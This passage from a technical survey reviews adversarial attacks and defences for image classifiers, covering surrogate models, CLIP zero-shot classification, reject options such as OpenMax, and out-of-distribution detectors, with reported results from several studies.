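An attack can miss its chosen class almost every time and still cause many errors. When Inkawhich and colleagues used "boat" as the proxy for "large vehicle" in the easier split, the feature attack made the target model predict "large vehicle" only 2.1% of the time but caused an error 59.9% of the time. In the Places365 results, targeted success was about two-fifths lower without a shared class, while the error rate was only five percentage points lower. The two groups contain different scenes, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the expectation that the lack of a shared class hurts untargeted attacks less than targeted ones.

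It is harder to say how much the untargeted attacker lost in total, because the study didn't run the same attacks with surrogates that had all the target's classes. On the two ImageNet splits, the class-score attack caused average error rates of 24% to 32% for every pair, however well the proxy worked. Some of those errors may come from disturbing the picture at all, but the study didn't measure how many answers random noise would change.

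A mismatched surrogate can also save queries. When the target class was "mustelids" (weasels and their relatives) and the proxy was "monkey", the feature attack reached the chosen class 24% of the time without further queries. With 500 queries to refine the result, the rate rose to 61%, compared with 12% for an attack that used only queries.

### CLIP as a surrogate

CLIP can score any class a person can name, so an attacker doesn't need to find a surrogate with suitable classes. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used one public CLIP model to make a single pattern that pushes many different pictures toward a chosen class. The attacker still shares the target's label set, because it knows the names of all the target's classes, but it has neither the target's weights nor its training images.

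With a budget of 32, the "ship" pattern worked on an average of 96.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, and the "hen" pattern on 67.1% of ImageNet test images. These targeted results also put a lower limit on untargeted success. Nearly every "hen" label is an error, since only one ImageNet test image in a thousand shows a hen, but the CIFAR-10 rate may include the tenth of test images that really are ships. A budget of 32 is also large; at 16, the CIFAR-10 rate was 71.1%.

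Ordinary targeted attacks became much weaker when the surrogate was CLIP instead of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Against ImageNet networks, the average success rate fell from 65.3% to 11.2% for FFT and from 66.9% to 28.2% for CGNC. Differences in how the networks learned are a more likely cause than missing class names, because the CLIP surrogate also worked as a classifier for the same task.

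Xu and colleagues also tested their patterns for ImageNet's classes on image search engines and chatbots. They submitted 100 altered images, and the patterns succeeded up to 84% of the time. They sorted the search results into four groups, from the target category to unrelated classes, so a search engine's success rate depends on which groups count as successes. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) extends the single-pattern idea to several CLIP surrogates, choosing suitable ones at each step, and reports that its patterns transfer across datasets, subject areas, models and tasks.

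An attacker with access to CLIP's weights may not need the target's class names. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new defence for CLIP against several attacks, including "label-free" ones. With a budget of 4, one label-free attack reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 0.1%, and an attack that used the names reduced it to zero. With the defence in place, accuracy was 42.4% under the label-free attack and 34.6% under the other. Knowing the names therefore made almost no difference against the undefended model, but it lowered the defended model's accuracy by about eight more points.

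### When the user supplies the names

CLIP's own label set is also unusual, because a user can change it without retraining the network. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write the score for class $k$ as the cosine between the image's features and those of a short text, such as "A photo of a cat":

$$s_k(x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big).$$

Here $\phi$ computes features from images, $\psi$ computes them from text, and $t_k$ is the text for class $k$. The classifier outputs the class name with the highest score.

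Now fix the picture, the perturbation budget and the correct name $y$. Let $S$ be a list of names that includes $y$, and let $T$ be a longer list that contains everything in $S$. An altered picture $x'$ is an untargeted success with the short list if

$$\max_{k\in S,\,k\neq y}s_k(x')>s_y(x').$$

A name's score depends only on the picture and that name, so adding other names leaves it unchanged. The highest wrong score in $T$ is therefore at least as high as the highest wrong score in $S$:

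$$\max_{k\in T,\,k\neq y}s_k(x')\;\ge\;\max_{k\in S,\,k\neq y}s_k(x')>s_y(x').$$

Every altered image that succeeds with the short list of labels also succeeds with the long one, and the extra labels may allow more images to succeed. Over a fixed set of images, the best attainable success rate is therefore at least as high with the long list.

For example, a user might offer the names "cat", "dog" and "truck" for a picture of a cat, and then add "lynx" and "fox". The scores below are invented.

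| Name | Unaltered picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| dog | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| truck | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| lynx | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| fox | 0.22 | 0.23 |

With three labels, the model still classifies the altered picture as "cat". Suppose no other change within the budget makes "dog" or "truck" score higher than "cat" either, so the picture is safe. With five labels, the model classifies the same altered picture as "lynx", and the attack succeeds.

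For targeted attacks, by contrast, adding names to the list can only lower the best attainable success rate or leave it unchanged. To make the classifier answer "dog", the attacker has to raise the score for "dog" above the score for every other name, including the added ones.

The proof covers only the best possible attack under the conventional rule. PGD might do worse with a longer list, because the added labels change its loss and may misdirect the search. The proof also doesn't cover attacks judged by whether the prediction changes. If the user adds "tabby cat" and it becomes the clear first answer for the unaltered image, the prediction may be harder to change than before. An evaluator who scores by meaning might accept "tabby cat" as correct, so adding it could turn an error into a correct answer. The proof also doesn't apply to networks retrained for a new list, such as the five-class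 targets in CG-Attack's Case 2, because retraining changes the scores of the old classes too.

### The starting accuracy changes as well

A longer list of names can also cause the classifier to make more mistakes before the attack, which affects any success rate computed only on initially correct images. Suppose the classifier gets 90 of 100 images right with three names, and 45 of those stay right under the best attack. With five names, it gets 70 right before the attack, and 40 of those stay right. The attack's success rate falls from 50% to about 43%, even though the classifier gets fewer images right under attack.

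| Measure | Three names | Five names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack, $a$ | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy under the attack, $r$ | 45% | 40% |
| Success on initially correct images, $1-r/a$ | 50% | 43% |

The attacker can now cause an error on 60 pictures instead of 55, but the reported success rate has fallen from 50% to 43%. With the longer list, the classifier gets 20 more pictures wrong without any attack, and the filter removes them. These were probably pictures on which the correct name, such as "cat", scored only slightly higher than the next name. Such pictures are also the easiest to attack.

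Robust accuracy, $r$, moves in the direction the proof requires. If a study reports only the filtered success rate, a reader can't tell whether a longer list made the classifier more robust or merely removed the easy targets.

### CLIP's robustness across datasets

Studies of CLIP usually report accuracy over all test images, so they avoid the problem with the filter. They test CLIP on many datasets, each with its own list of class names, and the undefended model fails on nearly all of them. When Wang and colleagues attacked CLIP on 16 datasets, using ten steps of PGD with a budget of only 1, its average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 1.0%.

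The Backdoor as Probe defence makes a small edit to the network so that one internal signal responds strongly to attacked images. When the signal passes a threshold, the defence alters the image slightly to undo the attack. With this defence, average accuracy was 52.3% under the same attack and 61.1% on unaltered images. The table shows seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Names | CLIP, unaltered | CLIP, attacked | Defended, unaltered | Defended, attacked |
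|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 2 | 48.4% | 7.4% | 48.6% | 52.8% |
| STL10 | 10 | 97.5% | 4.8% | 96.7% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.1% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 59.6% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 55.8% |
| Country211 | 211 | 17.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 63.9% | 0.0% | 60.3% | 39.6% |

These results don't isolate the effect of a longer list of class names, because the images change along with the names. STL10 and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes and share nine of them, yet the defended model scored 93.4% on STL10 and 59.1% on CIFAR-10. STL10's images are larger and clearer, which may explain much of the gap. To isolate the effect of the list, an evaluator would have to keep the same images, add names in stages, and report accuracy before and after the attack at each stage.

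In the PCAM row, the defended model was more accurate on attacked tissue samples than on unaltered ones, and the same happened on a dataset of aircraft. The best possible attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unaltered. The attack used here was therefore less effective than doing nothing, so on these datasets at least, the measured accuracy overstates the defended model's robustness.

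At a budget of 4, the defended model's average accuracy fell from about 42% under PGD to about 22% under a stronger attack from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. R-TPT, a rival defence that adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each picture, fell from about 35% to 30%, so the ranking of the two defences reversed. Wang and colleagues also tried an attack designed to cause an error while keeping the internal signal weak. On ImageNet with a budget of 1, it reduced the defended model's accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%.

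The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters in other studies too. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) proposed a defence that alters an incoming picture to move its features away from their original position. It raised average accuracy on 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% at a budget of 1, against an attacker who had the network's weights but didn't know about the defence. The same defence averaged 24.5% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

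A developer can instead fine-tune CLIP on attacked images, but the class names used in training can affect the result. Schlarmann and colleagues explain that TeCoA trains the image features against one fixed list of names, which can distort the features for names not on the list. Their own method, FARE, uses no names. It trains the network to keep an attacked image's features close to those the original CLIP gave the unaltered image.

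Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with both methods on TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, and then tested it on the 16 other datasets.

| Model | TinyImageNet, unaltered | TinyImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, unaltered | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 57.6% | 0.2% | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| TeCoA | 70.9% | 48.6% | 40.3% | 26.5% |
| FARE | 73.6% | 25.5% | 51.0% | 20.0% |

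TeCoA's accuracy under attack was much lower on the other datasets, but so was its accuracy without an attack. Under attack, it kept 69% of its unattacked accuracy on TinyImageNet and 66% on the other datasets. Its robustness therefore seems to have carried over fairly well to new class names and images, but its ability to recognise the images did not. FARE kept more of that ability but was less robust. Each dataset has both new class names and new images, so the results can't show how much of either model's loss came from the names.

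## Whether a classifier that can refuse to answer is safer

Adding more class names gives an attacker more wrong answers to aim for, but adding the answer "unknown" might make a classifier safer. A CIFAR-10 classifier could then answer correctly when shown a mushroom, which belongs to none of its ten classes, and it would not have to guess when an attack has made a cat hard to distinguish from a dog. How much this helps depends on how the classifier decides when to refuse, because an attacker can target that decision too.

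### Thresholds and OpenMax

The simplest reject option is a threshold $\tau$. The classifier answers "unknown" if its softmax confidence is too low, or, under another common rule, if its highest logit is too low:

$$\max_i F_i(x)<\tau\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_i Z_i(x)<\tau.$$

Softmax confidence doesn't change when all the logits fall by the same amount, so only the second rule can detect such a drop. Developers often set the threshold $\tau$ so that the classifier accepts 95% of known images. With this setting, a self-service till would call an attendant for one in twenty listed items even when there is no attack.

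Researchers can also compare scores without choosing a threshold by using AUROC, the probability that a random known image gets a higher familiarity score than a random unknown one. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and at 0% every unknown image scores higher than every known one.

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult proposed in 2016, adds "unknown" as an extra class with its own logit. For each known class $i$ it computes a belief $w_i$, between 0 and 1, that the picture belongs there, and moves the rest of that class's logit to "unknown":

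$$\hat Z_i=w_iZ_i,\qquad \hat Z_{\text{unknown}}=\sum_i(1-w_i)Z_i.$$

The belief depends on the distance $d_i$ between the picture's features and the average features of the class:

$$w_i=1-r_i\Big(1-e^{-(d_i/\eta_i)^{m_i}}\Big).$$

The constants $\eta_i$ and $m_i$ come from the training pictures that lie farthest from their class average, and $r_i$ is largest for the top-ranked class. (Shao and colleagues print the formula without the inner "1 −", which would make the belief grow with distance. This is presumably a slip.)

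Suppose the mushroom has a logit of 5 for "frog", 3 for "ship" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Softmax gives "frog" a probability of 84%. If the picture is far enough from both class averages that the beliefs are 0.3 for "frog" and 0.5 for "ship", OpenMax lowers both logits to 1.5 and gives "unknown" a logit of 5. "Unknown" then has a probability of 90%, so OpenMax chooses it as the answer.

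An attacker can exploit a reject option in two ways. In false familiarity, the classifier accepts an unknown image as a known class. In false novelty, it rejects a known image. Both change the prediction, so a test that counts only changed predictions doesn't distinguish them. The attacker can still cause the conventional error of mistaking one known class for another, as when the till accepts an apple as a pear.

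### An attack on the features OpenMax uses

Bendale and Boult reported that OpenMax corrected or rejected many adversarial images, but they had generated those images using networks with an ordinary softmax layer. A year later, *Adversarial Robustness*, which Boult co-wrote, attacked OpenMax directly.

The attack chooses target values $t$ for the features that OpenMax reads, which in this case are the logits, and changes the picture to reduce the distance

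$$\tfrac12\|t-f(x')\|^2.$$

The attack stops when the classifier gives the chosen label, or after 500 steps. It was tested with an extreme target, with 100 for the chosen class and −100 for every other class, and with the average feature vector of the chosen class, which OpenMax compares a picture with.

The experiment used only 12 starting images: eight ImageNet photographs, two abstract patterns and two images of random noise. Each image was attacked toward all 999 or 1,000 available classes. The table averages the success rates over the 12 images.

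| Target values | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 99.8% | 79.9% |
| Average features of the chosen class | 98.3% | 98.3% |

OpenMax resisted about a fifth of the conventional attacks, perhaps because an extreme target pulls the features in a direction where no real picture of the class lies. It gave no protection against the attack that imitated its class averages. The changes were also hard to see. The altered photographs averaged at least 0.988 for every kind of attack on a scale of perceived similarity where 1 means identical to the original.

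The roughly 12,000 attacks in each cell used only a dozen pictures, and the results varied by picture. With extreme targets, OpenMax let through 91.0% of the attacks on a wine bottle and 64.5% of those on a marmot. An untargeted attacker needs to reach only one wrong class, and even for the marmot, the weaker attack reached more than 600.

A confidence threshold on top of OpenMax might have blocked some of these attacks. In one example, OpenMax recognised a stingray with 92.2% confidence before the attack, but labelled it "goldfish" with only 28.9% confidence afterwards. However, the attack stopped as soon as "goldfish" was the top answer, so a longer attack might have raised that confidence.

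### Raising one score or lowering them all

When the classifier uses a threshold, false familiarity should be easier to cause than false novelty, because the attacker needs to raise only one logit above $\tau$ rather than have every logit below it. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* tested this on TinyImageNet, with a network trained on 20 of the dataset's 200 classes and unknown images drawn from the other 180. Without an attack, the highest logit separated known from unknown images with an AUROC of 83%.

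An informed attacker knows whether each image belongs to a known class. They either raise the scores of unknown images only or lower the scores of known images only. The table shows the AUROC after each attack, so a lower number means a more damaging attack.

| Informed attack | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| False familiarity | 12% | 1% |
| False novelty | 34% | 6% |

False familiarity did more damage than false novelty in both cases, and taking many steps made both attacks much stronger. The iterative false novelty attack had a larger budget than the single-step one, 0.07 against 0.04, which may explain part of its improvement. When the attacker used both attacks together, known and unknown images almost completely swapped places in the ranking.

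An attacker who doesn't know which images are known and which are unknown has to treat them all alike. In the single-step tests of this kind, lowering every score (false novelty) damaged the ranking more than raising every score. Raising the scores made unknown images look familiar, but it also raised the scores of known images and left the order largely intact. Lowering the scores affected known images more than unknown ones, which mixed the two groups together.

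This advantage may not carry over to a deployed system, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a deployed system compares them with a threshold the developer has fixed. The uninformed false familiarity attack raised the median score above the 99th percentile of the original scores, so at least half of the altered images would pass almost any usable threshold. The false novelty attack could not push the median below the 1st percentile, so a very permissive threshold would still accept at least half of the images. With a fixed threshold, false familiarity may well be more dangerous even when the attacker is uninformed.

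Attackers who choose their own picture usually know what it shows, but they need the label set to know whether the classifier has a class for it. Keeping the label set secret could therefore make an informed attack harder. The experiment covers only one small network and one dataset, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

The researchers also tested the attack as a detector by measuring how much it changed an image's score. This gave an AUROC of 81%, slightly worse than using the highest logit alone, and the two scores were strongly correlated.

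### Passing the detector with a chosen label

Sehwag and colleagues had already found that ordinary targeted attacks slip past detectors that rely on confidence. Several of the same researchers then attacked the classifier and the detector together. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, measured the open-world target success rate. An altered outside image counts only if the detector accepts it and the classifier gives it the chosen label $t$:

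$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbf 1\big[D(x_i+\delta_i)\le\tau\ \text{ and }\ C(x_i+\delta_i)=t_i\big].$$

Here $D$ is the detector's score for how unfamiliar a picture looks. The attack uses PGD to minimise

$$\lambda D(x')+L(x',t),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ balances getting past the detector against reaching the label. The attacker has to know both parts of the system.

Song and colleagues tested six detectors on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, setting each to accept 95% of known images. The attacks started from digits, photographs from three sources and two kinds of noise. For digits and photographs, the success rate exceeded 93% in 20 of the 24 combinations of detector and image source. In the clearest exception, a detector based on reconstructing the picture caught every altered digit, but it still missed over 80% of the altered photographs from each source. Attacks that started from noise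 were less reliable, with success rates from 0% to 99.6%.

The rate before the attack matters here as well. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features lie from the nearest class after allowing for their normal variation, accepted 97.3% of altered internet photographs, but it had accepted 76.5% of the same photographs before they were altered. It had accepted no more than 10.8% of the other unaltered photographs or the unaltered digits, so a developer who tested only those would have thought it reliable.

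Unknown images that resemble a known class can also fool a classifier without an attacker. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) points out that classifiers accept such images with high confidence, so raising the threshold is a poor remedy. Its method instead accepts an image only if there is enough evidence specific to the predicted class. The paper reports substantially fewer confident false acceptances on datasets that include birds and aircraft.

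### What adversarial training gains and loses

Song and colleagues repeated their attacks on a network they had trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the results for outside photographs from ImageNet.

| Detector | Ordinary network: accepted, unaltered | Ordinary network: chosen label, attacked | Trained network: accepted, unaltered | Trained network: accepted, attacked | Trained network: chosen label, attacked |
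|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7% | 100% | 72.8% | 49.2% | 20.0% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2% | 97.1% | 58.6% | 57.3% | 39.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 87.1% | 46.0% | 47.9% | 41.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 31.1% | 100% | 68.6% | 65.6% | 32.5% |
| Autoencoder | 53.5% | 82.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 25.6% |
| Deep-SVDD | 58.6% | 99.5% | 58.6% | 96.7% | 41.5% |

Adversarial training made it much harder for an attack to force a chosen label, but it also made four of the detectors far worse at recognising unaltered unknown images. The last two detectors don't use the classifier, so their results on unaltered images stayed the same. Song and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network's features for CIFAR-10 images and outside images overlapped considerably, which makes the two harder for a detector to tell apart.

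The ODIN row also shows how much the attacker's goal matters. The trained network looks fairly safe against the targeted attack, which reached the chosen label 20.0% of the time, but an untargeted attacker who only wants the photograph accepted could submit it unchanged and succeed 72.8% of the time. The targeted attack lowered the acceptance rate because it also had to push the photograph toward a particular label.

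### Defences for known and unknown images together

Shao and colleagues tried to protect both decisions with one network. During training on attacked images, the network filters noise out of its features, reconstructs the clean picture, and predicts how far the picture has been rotated. The last two tasks are meant to make the features describe more of the picture than its class alone requires. The researchers then add an OpenMax layer for testing.

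With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown, they measured how much each part contributed.

| Network and images | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, unaltered | 92.7% | 83.7% |
| Undefended, attacked | 8.6% | 45.9% |
| Adversarial training alone, attacked | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| Full defence, attacked | 72.8% | 69.6% |

Most of the gain comes from adversarial training, and the other parts add about three points to each measure. A separate test treated all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and pictures from two other datasets as unknown. It measured F1, a score that combines missed and false identifications across the classes. The defended network scored 44 to 47 under PGD, well above the undefended network's 4 to 7 but far below its 76 to 82 on unaltered images.

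The attacks raised the ordinary classification loss, using the network's own prediction as the label for unknown images. This pushes an unknown image away from its current class without directly optimizing for its acceptance, and the search did not account for the OpenMax layer. The 2017 attack easily imitated OpenMax's class averages, so these scores probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows the whole system.

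Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, took a different approach. Their network has no reject option, but the idea behind it comes from open-set recognition. They argue that attacks exploit "open space", the regions far from any training example. A standard unit in a network computes $\max(0,x)$, so its response can keep growing however far the input $x$ strays from the training data. They replaced it with a tent-shaped function,

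$$\max(0,\;\delta-|x|),$$

where $\delta$ is now the width that the network learns for the tent. The response peaks at zero and disappears once the input is more than $\delta$ away.

On CIFAR-10, the network kept an average accuracy of 73.5% under six white-box attacks, compared with 41.8% for adversarial training, but its accuracy fell to 23.7% under the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The high scores look suspicious. Accuracy under DeepFool was 83.4%, barely below the 85.3% on unaltered images, even though DeepFool has no limit on the size of its changes, so an effective search should nearly always find an error. PGD with many steps also did slightly less damage than a single-step attack.

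Both results suggest that the attacks searched poorly, probably because the tent's gradient is zero outside its width and so gives the search no direction. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses another defence that replaces the usual function with one that deliberately disrupts gradients, and notes that earlier work had called this kind of masking a fundamental flaw. Rozsa and Boult ran standard attacks from a software library, and an attack adapted to the tent might do much better. Their results are therefore weak evidence that reducing open space makes a network robust.

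### Several meanings of robust detection

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, distinguish attacks on the classifier from attacks on the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. They tested 16 detectors that a developer can add to a trained network. Their attacks altered known images to fool the classifier but were not designed to fool the detector, which scored well if it rejected the altered images.

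Twelve of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 6% against PGD with a budget of 4 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, which means that they usually rated the altered images as more familiar than ordinary ones. PGD drives the network to a confident wrong answer, and many detectors use confidence as a measure of familiarity. The detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 99.95% against PGD, but 49.2%, no better than guessing, against DeepFool, which stops just across the decision boundary.

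Even the near-perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would stop an attacker who knows about it. When Song and colleagues included the Mahalanobis score in their attack, between 88% and 98% of altered digits and photographs got past it. The comparison is indirect because those were unknown images on a CIFAR-10 network, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on the 99.95%.

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should do with an altered picture of a known class. Lorenz and colleagues reward it for rejecting the picture. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) counts that as an error, because an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. A detector that rejected every altered picture would get a perfect score in the first evaluation and fail on all the known images in the second.

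The same model can be judged safe or unsafe depending on whether a rejected image counts as a success for the attacker. In Lorenz and colleagues' tests, PGD made a CIFAR-10 network misclassify 99.9% of images. The table shows how successful the attack was with different detectors attached, under both ways of counting.

| Detector | A rejection counts | A rejection doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
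| Softmax confidence | at least 99.9% | about 99% |
| Distance to nearest training images | at least 99.9% | about 65% |
| Mahalanobis distance | at least 99.9% | about 48% |

The right-hand column shows the share of attacked images that each detector accepted, nearly all with a wrong label. The left-hand column follows the conventional rule of counting "unknown" as a wrong answer for a known image. Under that rule, a reject option can never lower an attack's success rate on known images, and it raises the rate whenever it rejects a correct answer.

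Ignoring rejections has the opposite problem, because a classifier that refused every image would count as perfectly safe. The bird-or-bicycle contest therefore limited how often a model could abstain on ordinary pictures. When a classifier at a till rejects an apple, an attendant has to deal with it. That is a small loss compared with charging for the wrong item, unless the attacker's aim is to keep every attendant busy.

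### Attackers who know the defence

Recent defended detectors report much better results, but they were tested against different attackers. Li and colleagues train a network on attacked images and reject an image if its features lie too far from those of the training images. Their method, which needs no outside images for training, had an average AUROC of 94.8% with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and six other datasets as the unknown ones. ATD, an earlier defence that does train on outside images, scored 87.4%.

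That average covers unaltered images and five standard attacks, each with 10 steps and a budget of 8. These attacks normally target class scores, but the detector relies on distances between features, so an attack on those distances might do better. At a budget of 16, PGD roughly doubled the share of unknown images that the detector missed. CIFAR-100 was harder to protect. The method still beat ATD there, but it missed about half of the unknown images when set to accept 95% of known ones.

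Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, used a more demanding test that attacks the detector's score directly, making known images look unknown and unknown images look known. Under 1,000 steps of PGD at a budget of 8, none of the competing detectors they tested did better than guessing.

Mirzaei and Mathis's defence, AROS, takes the features of an adversarially trained classifier and generates artificial "unknown" features in regions where known classes are rare. It then passes each picture's features through a layer that acts like a physical system with stable resting points. Small disturbances should die away, so an altered picture settles near the same point as the original. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, they report an AUROC of 80.1% under attack, up from 37.8% for earlier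 work. With the datasets swapped, it was 67.0%, up from 29.0%.

An attack on the final score tests a defence much better than one that ignores the detector. It can still fail if the defence hides useful gradients, and Mirzaei and Mathis say that layers of this kind are susceptible to vanishing gradients. They also used AutoAttack and a version of it that adjusts itself automatically, but both are general-purpose attacks that were not designed for AROS.

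*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) adapted the attack to its own defence. It studies a related task, in which a detector must recognise abnormal pictures after seeing only a few normal ones. The attacker calculates gradients through every part of the defence, using substitutes for steps that have no usable gradient and averaging over any randomness. At a budget of 8, the defended detector's AUROC was 67.1%, 62.5% and 55.4% on three datasets. On most measures, the adapted attack lowered the score by 5 to 10 points more than 20 steps of ordinary PGD did.
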